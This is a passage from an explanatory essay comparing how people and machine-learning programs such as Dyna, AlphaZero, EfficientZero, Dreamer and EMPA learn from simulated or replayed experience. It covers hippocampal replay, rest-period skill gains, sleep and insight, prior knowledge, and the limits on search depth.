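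The method may also miss real replay. In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern and colleagues (2025) found no replay in people resting after a learning task. They then added artificial replays to real recordings, and their analysis detected them only when there was more than one per second. If real replay is rarer than that, failing to detect it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

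### Which memories are worth replaying?

A brain that can replay only some of its memories would do best to choose the useful ones. In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018), Mattar and Daw worked out which those would be. They assumed that a learner uses each replay to update its stored value for one action, as a Dyna learner does. The benefit of replaying a memory is then

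gain × need.

Gain is the extra reward the learner can expect each time it returns to a place because replay has changed what it would do there. Need is how often the learner can expect to be in that place in the future, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a maze has two junctions, and the left turn at each is a dead end. The right turn at the first junction leads to the second, and the right turn at the second leads to cheese. A run ends at the cheese or at a dead end, so a rat that turns at random will reach the cheese on one run in four. Suppose the rat has just found the cheese for the first time and is back at the first junction. It remembers the run, but its habits haven't changed yet.

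| Memory | Benefit of replaying it now | Benefit after replaying the cheese turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right at the second junction (to the cheese) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Turning right at the first junction | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

If the rat replays the turn to the cheese, it will always go right at the second junction instead of half the time, so the gain is 0.5. It currently reaches that junction on half its runs, so the need is also 0.5. Replaying the first junction would achieve nothing yet, because the rat has no stored value for the second. Once it has replayed the turn to the cheese, the second junction has a high value, and replaying the first junction teaches the rat to go there. Replaying the second junction raises the chance of reaching the cheese from 25% to 50%, and then replaying the first raises it to 100%. Each increase equals the benefit in the table.

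The best order in this maze is backward from the cheese, which matches the backward replay that researchers see when rats stop to eat. Before a run, the rat often has no new reward to learn from, so need matters more, and it is highest for the places just ahead. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* explains that the theory therefore predicts mostly forward replay before a run and backward replay after one. Its abstract suggests that the same mechanism could go wrong in rumination and craving, where people keep returning to the same thoughts.

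Mattar and Daw describe which memories would be best to replay in principle, but leave open how a brain could find them. Calculating the gain from a replay means working out what the replay would change, which takes most of the computation needed for the replay itself. Theories of efficient planning have the same problem when they assume that people know which thoughts are worth having. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* offers a possible shortcut, in which the learner picks memories based on how often it has had each experience and how the environment is laid out, without calculating gains. The model learned to navigate simple mazes almost as well as Mattar and Daw's.

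Replay may also help preserve memories, a purpose the formula leaves out. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, as the theory predicts. But after learning the result, they replayed the paths they had visited less often recently. Wimmer and colleagues interpret this as a way to preserve memories that might otherwise fade. A person who replayed only the paths they expected to need soon could forget the way to a place they visit once a year.

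### Do people make better decisions after offline simulation?

If people use offline simulation to train their habits, they should sometimes change a choice without any new experience of making it. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) tested this in four experiments, the first with 119 students. The task had four phases:

1. People learned that option A led to a green screen and option B to a blue one.
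2. They chose between A and B for money. A paid slightly more.
3. They made choices only on the green and blue screens, and learned that the blue screen paid far more.
4. They chose between A and B again, without seeing the results until the end.

The last phase ended before the colored screens, so A was still the better choice. A planner who understood this would choose A. A model-free learner would also choose A, because nothing since the second phase had changed its stored values for A and B. But if people mentally simulate the whole task during the third phase and use these simulations to update their stored values, B's value rises because it leads to the blue screen. In the last phase, they would then choose B out of habit, even though the blue screen no longer follows.

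People did shift towards B. They shifted less if they had to do a distracting task during the third phase, which would leave less capacity for simulation. A rest before the last phase counteracted the distraction. Gershman and colleagues concluded that people's choices fit a Dyna-like system better than planning and habit systems that compete with each other. They also say that other versions of those two systems could probably produce the same results. For example, someone who wrongly thought that the colored screens still counted would choose B by ordinary planning. The fourth experiment checked for this by distracting people during the last phase instead.

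Momennejad and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain, to look for the simulation itself. Their 24 participants played thieves who searched buildings for money. From a starting room they could go left or right to a side room, each with two places to look. After learning the best route, they spent some time only in the side rooms. In half of the rounds, the amounts of money there changed so that the other side room became the better choice. Participants then returned to the starting room and chose again. To choose correctly, they had to combine the new amounts with what they already knew about which way led to which room.

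People had three 30-second rests while they were in the side rooms. The starting room had a picture of one type (such as a face), and the side rooms had pictures of another type (such as landscapes). Brain activity that resembled the response to faces would therefore suggest that someone was thinking about the starting room, which they hadn't seen for a while. Momennejad and colleagues ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid picking up leftover activity from the task.

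When the money had moved, people with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better route (correlation 0.54). There was no reliable link when the money hadn't moved (−0.13), and activity related to the side rooms didn't predict switching either. These comparisons make it less likely that the people who switched were simply more alert. The activity was strongest in the first rest, when the new amounts were most surprising, which fits the idea that surprises trigger replay.

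With only 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't prove that the activity caused better choices. Functional MRI is too slow to show a sequence lasting a fifth of a second, so Momennejad and colleagues measured whether brain activity associated with the starting room reappeared, not whether people replayed a route. The participants were also awake with nothing to do, so some may have been deliberately working out what to do next, which would make this imagination as well as offline simulation.

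People may also update how much they value their options as soon as they see a result. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports that people's ratings of their options changed as if, after each result, they had worked out what they should have chosen. This effect didn't show up in their choices alone.

### Do people learn a skill during ten-second rests?

The boldest claim about offline learning concerns very short breaks. In *A Rapid Form of Offline Consolidation in Skill Learning*, Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues (2019) asked 27 people to type the sequence 4-1-3-2-4 with their left hand as many times as they could in ten seconds, then rest for ten seconds, for 36 rounds. Almost all the improvement came in the first 11 rounds, when people sped up by 2.37 keypresses per second.

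Bönstrup and colleagues divided this improvement into changes within practice periods and changes across the rests between them. For changes within a practice period, they compared typing speed on the first and last correct sequences. For changes across a rest, they compared the last correct sequence before it with the first one after it. Changes within practice periods totalled −0.32 keypresses per second, which was not reliably different from zero, while changes across rests totalled 2.69. By this measure, all of the improvement came across rests, and these gains were almost four times the 0.73 gained overnight. Bönstrup and colleagues suggested that replay might be responsible for the gains across rests.

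The measure has a serious weakness, because it can count recovery from fatigue as learning. Suppose someone's skill rises from 3.0 to 3.4 keypresses per second during ten seconds of practice, but their fingers tire and slow them down by 0.4. They type at 3.0 at both the start and the end. After a rest, they type at 3.4. All of the learning happened during practice, but the calculation attributes it all to the rest.

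Bönstrup and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* (2020), with 951 people in four online experiments. One experiment, with 389 people, reproduced the original result. In another, people practiced for only five seconds at a time, which should have been less tiring, and still improved about as much across rests. In a third, people who typed a different sequence immediately after each practice period learned slightly more slowly than people who did so ten seconds later. This could mean a new memory needs a few seconds to stabilize, but the difference was small and only just statistically reliable.

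*Comparison of online, offline, and hybrid hypotheses of motor sequence learning* (Gupta and Rickard, 2024) compared several mathematical models of learning. Some included reactive inhibition, a temporary slowing that builds up when people repeat a movement and wears off when they stop. The model without reactive inhibition in which people learn only during rests fitted worst. The best fit overall came from a model with reactive inhibition in which people learn during both practice and rest. But the best model differed between the four groups, and in one group it was a model with reactive inhibition in which people learn only during rests.

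Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition* by taking the rests away. They studied 85 people in a laboratory and 358 online. One group practiced in ten-second periods with ten-second rests, and the other practiced for the same total time without stopping. The group with rests typed faster during training, but the two groups did equally well in tests afterwards. They were already level in a test only three seconds after training, so the result does not depend on the group without rests catching up during the five-minute break before some of the other tests.

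Das and colleagues also gave some people sequences that never repeated, so there was no particular sequence to learn or replay. These people sped up across rests as much as people who practiced the same sequence every time. The advantage of repeating a sequence appeared during practice, which suggests that people learned the sequence then.

Part of the speed-up after a rest comes from people planning their first few keypresses before they start. When Das and colleagues prevented this by showing people only one upcoming key at a time, the gains shrank but didn't disappear. Recovery from tiredness or reactive inhibition probably explains much of the remaining gain.

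Researchers usually measure typing speed from the first keypress, which leaves out the time people spend preparing. *Incorporating motor preparation time transforms micro-offline gains into micro-offline losses*, a preprint from April 2026, included this time for thirty adults, and the average gain became a loss. For example, someone might type five keys in 1.5 seconds just before a rest and in 1.25 seconds just after it, raising their speed from 3.3 to 4.0 keypresses per second. But if they also spent 0.7 seconds preparing before the first key after the rest, including that time lowers the second speed to 2.6.

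The reversal shows how much the apparent gain depends on when researchers start timing, but it doesn't mean that people get worse while resting. Someone in the middle of typing doesn't have to stop and prepare, so counting preparation time makes the sequence after a rest look slow for a reason unrelated to skill.

Researchers who argue that people learn during rests have replied with new kinds of evidence. In *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning*, Kistler, Fakhreddine and colleagues (2026) filmed the fingers of 20 adults as they learned the sequence. The participants gradually merged separate keypresses into smooth movements of several fingers. Their movement patterns changed about twice as much across rests as during practice, and those whose patterns changed more across rests learned more. Kistler and colleagues found no sign that fatigue disrupted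 the movements. They also cite studies that link gains across rests to hippocampal ripples in people, and one in which disturbing monkeys' brain activity during rests reduced the gains.

However, Kistler and colleagues found that people used certain movement patterns mainly at the start of a practice period. That alone could make movements before and after a rest differ, even if nobody learned anything during the rest. The study also didn't include a group that practiced without rests.

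A similar problem affects attempts to detect learning in brain recordings. *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning* (2025) used MEG to identify which finger people were moving, with about 94% accuracy. The index finger presses the first and last keys of the sequence, and the brain patterns for those presses became more distinct, mainly across rest periods. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that signals from neighboring keypresses overlap in time. The last press comes right after another finger's movement, while the first press after a rest follows no movement. The brain patterns could differ for that reason, and the difference would grow as people typed faster.

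The comparison of training with and without rests is the most informative of these experiments because it tests how skilled people became, regardless of how the improvement is divided between practice and rest. It suggests that short rests mostly reveal what people learned during practice. The brain may still replay the sequence in those ten seconds, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody has shown that this replay makes people more skilled in the end.

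### Does sleep help people solve problems?

During sleep, the brain goes for hours without new input that could interfere with old memories. A long-standing theory is that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them during sleep, which gradually strengthens the same memories in the cortex. This could protect what people have learned, but solving a new problem requires more, because the sleeper has to find something they didn't know before.

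The typists in the 2019 study were 0.73 keypresses per second faster the next day than at the end of training. But by the end of training they had started to slow down within practice periods, so some of the overnight gain may be recovery from that slowing.

The best-known evidence that sleep helps people solve problems comes from *Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner and colleagues, 2004). People worked through strings of numbers using a slow method, without knowing that a hidden rule would let them skip most of the steps. After eight hours, 13 of the 22 people who had slept found the rule, compared with 5 of 22 in each of two groups that had stayed awake.

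Later results have been inconsistent. Schönauer and colleagues (2018) found that sleep didn't help people solve classic insight problems or work out how magic tricks were done. Brodt and colleagues found in *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving* (2018) that taking a break helped, but sleeping during it added nothing. These experiments show that the benefit isn't general, but they don't show that Wagner's original result was wrong, because they used different problems.

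Researchers also disagree about which stage of sleep matters. Lacaux and colleagues (2021) gave people a hidden-rule task like Wagner's and let them rest for 20 minutes. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep, 83% later found the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who fell into deeper sleep. Löwe and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse with a different task, in which people could discover that the color of some moving dots gave away the answer. Of those who reached the deeper stage, 86% had the insight, compared with 64% of those who slept only lightly and 56% of those who stayed awake. Neither study controlled who fell asleep, so those who slept may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

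Dreams offer a more direct way to see what a sleeper is simulating. In a study by Konkoly and colleagues (2026), 20 people tried to solve puzzles, each with its own soundtrack. The researchers then played the soundtracks of some of the unsolved puzzles while the participants were in REM sleep. Three-quarters of the participants dreamed about parts of the puzzles. The next day, people solved 42% of the puzzles that had appeared in their dreams and 17% of the others. The dreams may have helped, but people may also have dreamed more about puzzles that interested them or that they had nearly solved.

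There is reasonable evidence that people sometimes solve a problem after sleeping on it, but much weaker evidence that simulation during sleep is the reason. Sleep also leaves people rested and lets them forget a wrong approach they were stuck on.

### How much do people simulate?

The speeds of deliberate simulation and replay give a rough upper limit on how many states a person could simulate in eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. A state here is one simulated situation, such as a position on a route.

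| Kind of simulation | Seconds per state | States in eight hours without a pause | States if it fills 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.8 | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| Replay at the slowest measured speed | 0.2 | 144,000 | 7,200 |
| Replay at the fastest measured speed | 0.04 | 720,000 | 36,000 |

Replay comes in brief bursts, and few people could plan deliberately for eight hours. The 5% in the last column is only an illustration, because researchers don't have a good estimate of how often people replay. If 5% were right, even the fastest replay would cover no more states in a night than eight hours of uninterrupted deliberate simulation. None of the figures reaches the 1.1 million situations in a search tree with ten options at each of six steps.

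The number of states is also a poor guide to how much people gain. In the maze with the cheese, two well-chosen replays raised the rat's chance of success from 25% to 100%, so more replays would not have helped. Repeating mostly familiar routes may protect the brain's memories, but it doesn't explore new plans.

The total could be higher than these figures suggest. Researchers using MEG can find only the sequences they have trained a program to recognize. If someone resting in the scanner replayed an argument from that morning or planned dinner, a program trained to recognize a face, a house, a shoe and a tree would miss it. Different parts of the brain might also simulate different things at the same time. The motor system predicts the results of movements all day, and nobody has counted those predictions as states.

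Researchers don't know how much useful simulation people do without noticing, which makes it hard to compare how much people and machines simulate. To measure it, they would need to know how often replay occurs in people, how much of it recombines experience instead of repeating it, and how much it changes what people later do. The last is the hardest to establish. Researchers can interrupt the ripples that accompany replay in a rat and see whether it still finds the food, but they have no equally precise way to stop replay in a healthy person.

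## Do machines learn more from simulated experience than people do?

A programmer can count every step that a machine simulates, which nobody can do for a person. Some programs simulate thousands of steps for each one they take in the real world and can learn to play a video game well in about two hours of real play.

### How Dyna mixes real and simulated experience

The computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced Dyna around 1990. In its simplest form, a Dyna program repeats this loop:

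1. Take a real action and observe what follows.
2. Adjust the stored value of that action.
3. Record in the internal model what the action led to.
4. Pick an action from memory, use the model to predict its result, and adjust the stored value as if it had just happened. Do this many times before the next real action.

Suppose a corridor takes ten moves to cross and has a reward at the end. A simple model-free learner updates each move's value using only what comes immediately after it. On the first trip, it learns the value of only the tenth move. On each later trip, it learns the value of the move before, so after the first trip it needs nine more, or 90 more real moves, to learn the value of the first move.

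A Dyna learner can do this after one trip. If it simulates the moves backward from the reward, it needs nine simulated moves. If it picks moves at random, the useful one comes up one time in ten, so it needs about 90. Simulation lets it make full use of what it already knows without walking the corridor again, though it provides no new information.

### AlphaZero's millions of practice games

A Dyna program has to learn its model from experience. AlphaZero, the program whose chess concepts grandmasters later studied, started with a perfect one, because its programmers gave it the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned by playing against itself:

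1. A neural network looks at the position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network suggests and that have turned out well so far.
3. It plays a move, favoring those it simulated most often.
4. After the game, it adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

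The network starts out random, but the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves it, and the improved network makes the next search better.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialized chips. A person playing five games a day would need about 24,000 years to play that many. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

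It is hard to say whether the games AlphaZero learned from were real or simulated. A simulated game of chess follows exactly the same rules as a real one, so AlphaZero could learn as much from it. A robot learning to walk has no simulator that exact, so it must learn from experience what happens when it moves its legs.

### Learning an Atari game in two hours

Atari video games are a common test for programs that also have to learn the model. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the results of its actions and then searches among those predictions. It predicts only an internal summary that helps it predict rewards and choose moves, not the whole screen.

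MuZero plays Atari games very well after a great deal of practice, but badly after only two hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues traced this to three problems and built EfficientZero to fix them:

- Rewards are too rare to teach an accurate model. EfficientZero also compares each predicted summary with one made from the picture that actually came next.
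- It is hard to predict exactly when a reward will come. In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but not in which frame. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead.
- Old recordings show the results of playing badly. EfficientZero uses its current model to estimate how well it would do now from the same situations.

Researchers score these programs with the formula

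(program's score − score from random play) ÷ (human score − score from random play),

so 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the human. The human scores come from professional play, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes, after about two hours of practice on each game. EfficientZero averaged 1.94 across 26 games, and its median was 1.09. Without the check on predicted summaries, the average fell to 0.88.

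*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the average to 2.43 and the median to 1.29, again with about two hours of play per game. But the program beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games, and Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix together contributed about half of the total used to calculate the average.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Score relative to human |
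|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The program does best where quick reactions bring frequent rewards. In Private Eye, rewards are rare and a player has to explore a large area to find them. Simulation doesn't help much with this search, because a model can't predict a reward the program has never found.

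### How much does EfficientZero simulate?

Ye and colleagues trained the original EfficientZero with 120,000 updates, each using 256 recorded positions, and each search ran 50 simulations. At one search per position, the program would have made roughly 1.5 billion simulated steps, compared with 100,000 real ones. Playing that many steps nonstop at the games' normal speed would take three and a half years. The true number of simulated steps is probably higher, because the program also ran extra searches to update its estimates.

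Machines can perform better with fewer simulations. In simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 did better with 8 simulations per search than an older method did with 50, because it chose more carefully which actions to simulate.

A program can also learn quickly without searching a model. BBF, a program in Wang and colleagues' comparison, trains a large network on the same recordings many times. Its average was 2.25 and its median was 0.92, so it nearly matched EfficientZero V2's average but not its median. Much of these programs' success may therefore come from reusing real experience thoroughly, and imagining new sequences of events is only one way to do that.

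Some newer systems are designed for breadth rather than the highest score. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses a single model for all 26 games and scores 1.10, less than half of EfficientZero V2's average. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) examines how a model's size affects learning, both for separate games and for all 26 together. The hard games remain difficult for newer programs. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes another fast-learning program and reports a score of 1,183 points in Alien, about a sixth of the human score.

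### Practicing Minecraft inside a learned model

In Minecraft, players explore a large world made of blocks, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, they have to make a series of tools, ending with an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to do this, or around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. It practiced in imagined sequences while continuing to play the real game. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of nonstop play at Minecraft's usual 20 steps per second.

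Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

1. It watched 2,541 hours of recorded human play, along with the players' actions, and learned to predict what would happen next.
2. It learned to imitate the players and to predict which situations would bring a reward.
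3. It practiced inside its own model. It started from a recorded situation, imagined what would follow from its actions, and became more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from how people play.

This is offline training in the machine-learning sense, because the program learned from a fixed set of recordings.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Another program, which started with knowledge from a large vision and language model but only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice helped Dreamer 4 most with the hardest steps.

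Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, or about one every 143 hours, which is far worse than an experienced player would do. But no person has learned Minecraft as Dreamer 4 did, by watching 106 days of video without touching the controls.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the model instead of the real game. The person completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model they tested this way. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks, so a program practicing there would wrongly learn that it doesn't need to place the rest.

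Dreamer 4 was also trained on all the video but with the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, and it predicted the results of actions almost as well as when it had all the actions. A machine might therefore learn most of a world model from ordinary video, as people learn a good deal by watching others.

### Should imagined experience count?

When EfficientZero appeared in 2021, people working on AI argued online about whether it had really learned from two hours of experience. One of them compared it to someone who spends 15 minutes learning the rules of chess from a computer and then 8,000 years playing games in their head. Nobody would call that person a quick learner, despite their having so little real experience. On this view, comparisons between brains and machines should count the imagined games too.

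The comparison exaggerates the amount of simulation, since EfficientZero simulated years of play, not thousands of years. It also omits that the program keeps returning to the real game, where it can discover mistakes in its model. If the chess player never saw an en passant capture (an unusual pawn move) in those 15 minutes, none of the 8,000 years of imagined games would include one. A player who kept returning to real games would eventually see one.

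Others replied that if machines can learn from imagined games and people can't, that is simply an advantage of machines. For many practical purposes this is right. A robot can fall over a thousand times in simulation without breaking anything. Measures of sample efficiency also count only real experience.

But the number of imagined games matters for explaining how a machine learns. Suppose two students hear one lecture and get the same mark, but one studied for a year before the exam and the other took it straight away. We could learn little from the mark alone about how their minds differ. Likewise, EfficientZero's score doesn't show that it learns the way a person does, or that it gets as much out of each step of thought.

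People may also simulate a great deal without knowing it. Solutions sometimes come to mind unexpectedly, people dream about games they have been playing, and the brain replays recent experience. If these involve simulation, a fair comparison with machines would have to count them.

People probably don't simulate as much as EfficientZero, given the speeds that researchers have measured. To simulate 1.5 billion steps during two hours of play, a person would need to simulate more than 200,000 steps a second. The fastest replay covers about 25 steps a second. People can simulate larger steps, such as "get the key", while each of the program's steps covers a fraction of a second. But even if each human step covered five seconds of play, or about 70 of the program's steps, the program would still simulate more than a hundred times as much. People could match it only if their brains run many parallel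 simulations that nobody has detected.

Simulating may also take people's attention away from what they are doing. A driver mentally replaying an argument isn't paying full attention to the road, whereas a computer can run simulations on one chip while it plays the game on another.

### Were people ever starting from nothing?

By 2026, the debate had widened to include why machines seem to need so much more data than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving cars for years on billions of miles of driving. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians want and what a red light means, so some people argue that most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with a program that starts from nothing.

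Critics of this argument accept that the comparison is unfair but doubt that prior experience explains everything. If it did, they argue, engineers could give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in 30 hours, but nobody has done this. They also note that most of the information reaching a sighted person's brain comes through the eyes, yet people born blind generally reason just as well. So the amount of sensory data can't be the main reason people learn fast.

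The defenders reply that a program able to learn this way might be too large for a car's computer. The human brain has over 100 trillion connections, far more than such a computer can simulate. Larger networks often learn more from the same data, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports for DreamerV3.

### What happens when a game stops making sense

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

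| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as spikes that look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
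| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No helpful visual cues about objects, surfaces or similarity | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players could no longer guess what they were supposed to do, so they had to explore. In the hardest version, they moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the layout. Some gave up, so the 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty.

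The most general knowledge mattered most. Hiding which things were objects slowed players down more than hiding what the objects were. Even in the hardest version, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

Dubey and colleagues gave a learning program a smaller game to check that the altered games weren't just harder for any learner. The program did about equally well when they hid what the objects were, which things were objects, or which surfaces could be walked on. But it took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think it slowed down because its network was designed to treat similar-looking parts of an image in similar ways, so even this program had some built-in knowledge.

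People also played this smaller game. They needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the normal version and 6,500 to finish the one without familiar appearances, while the program needed about 4 million for each. Removing the familiar appearances cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The gap would be smaller with a program like EfficientZero, which learns from much less data. The players also still had plenty of other knowledge, so this doesn't show that the rest of the gap comes from people having a better learning algorithm.

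Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made a game in which a robot and a princess were visible and several rewards were hidden. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human-like assumptions

If prior knowledge helps people learn quickly, giving a program similar knowledge should help it too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a program called EMPA with such knowledge in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA assumes that a game contains different kinds of objects, that some chase or avoid others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left.

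EMPA learns a new game by repeating these steps:

1. Find the set of rules that best explains everything seen so far.
2. Look for two kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, and make a plan to bring them together.
3. Simulate the results of different actions under the current best rules, dividing large goals into smaller ones.
4. Act, watch what happens and revise the rules.

With only ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than 10³⁷ possible sets of rules to consider. But it assumes that all objects of one kind behave alike, so one observation can rule out a huge number of these sets. If a blue block kills the player once, EMPA will avoid every blue block from then on.

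Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They drew every object as a plain colored block, so people couldn't tell from its appearance what it did. They measured how efficiently a player learned with the formula

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two-thirds of them. People were more than 100 times as efficient as a standard model-free program in 67 games. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding fast creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, but the model-free program needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

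EMPA had two important advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. Its assumptions also came from the language programmers had used to write the games, so the true rules were always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less well.

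The assumptions weren't enough without simulation. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win any levels in many of the games. Prior knowledge and simulation therefore seem to work together. Someone who knows that keys open doors can simulate fetching the key without simulating many useless actions, such as walking into walls.

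### Telling the explanations apart

People may learn quickly because of what they already know, because their brains use better learning algorithms, or because they simulate a lot without noticing. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

If prior knowledge is the main reason people learn faster than machines, people should learn about as slowly as machines in a world where nothing they know applies. The hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game comes closer to such a world. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Researchers could also test the idea by training a machine on many different games and measuring how quickly it learns a new one.

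Chess is a useful comparison because knowing about ladders and spikes doesn't help with it. Someone who plays five games a day for 20 years plays about 36,500 games, and AlphaZero played roughly 1,200 times as many. This difference isn't strong evidence that people have a better learning algorithm, because AlphaZero became much stronger than any person, and people also learn from books and teachers that pass on lessons from millions of earlier games.

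To show that the brain has a better algorithm, researchers would need to compare people with a machine that has similar prior knowledge, a network of similar size and a similar amount of simulation. If people still learned faster from the same experience, a better algorithm would be the most likely explanation. No experiment so far comes close to matching all three.

If people learn through hidden simulation, they should get better at an unfamiliar game during a break, even if they don't play or deliberately think about it. They should improve more after a longer break and less if a demanding task keeps them busy. This is the easiest prediction to test. The typing results are a reason for caution, because people who took short rests ended up no more skilled than people who practiced without stopping. However, a new game might give the brain more to work out than a sequence of five keys.

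People learn so fast at first that they have little time for hidden simulation, which makes it less likely to be the main reason for their speed. Players finished the original version of Dubey and colleagues' game in less than two minutes, before they could rest or sleep. Even if their brains had replayed the game at the fastest measured speed the whole time, they would have simulated only about 2,700 situations. Hidden simulation has more time to affect learning that takes weeks or years, such as learning chess or driving.

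## Which human limits would a machine planner share?

EfficientZero could simulate more than a billion steps during two hours of play because computers don't have to work at the pace of human thought. Many limits on human planning come from the brain. People take about 0.8 seconds for each deliberate step of simulation, they seem able to imagine only one moving object at a time, and few could plan all day without a break. Engineers can avoid all three limits by using faster chips, running many simulations in parallel and letting the machine run overnight.

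The difference in speed already shows in practical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares AI agents with skilled professionals on software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. They write code faster and take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, while a person stops to test parts of it and look things up.

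Other limits come from the planning problem itself, so any machine would share them. The number of possible futures multiplies with every step, errors in the internal model can build up, and thinking can't reveal a fact that the planner has no evidence about. These limits are much less severe in some problems than in others.

### How much further a faster planner can see

A chess player has roughly 35 possible moves in a typical position. A planner that follows every line of play for N plies reaches 35 to the power N final positions. With a thousand times more computation, it can search x plies further, where 35 to the power x is 1,000:

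x = log 1,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.9.

That is about one more move by each side. At the start of a game of Go, where the first player can choose any of 361 points, the gain is only about 1.2 plies.

Pruning can double the gain without any risk of missing the best move. Suppose a program has found that a knight move leads to an even position. It then considers a rook move, and the first reply it examines wins the rook. The program can drop the rook move without examining the other 34 replies, because that one reply already makes the rook move worse than the knight move. Pruning saves the most work if the program always happens to examine the best moves first, because it then needs to consider every option at only about half of the plies.

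| Plies searched | Final positions, full search | Final positions, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

With ideal pruning, a thousand times more computation lets a program search about 3.9 plies deeper. Real programs gain less, because ideal pruning requires examining the best move first, and programs can't always identify that move before searching.

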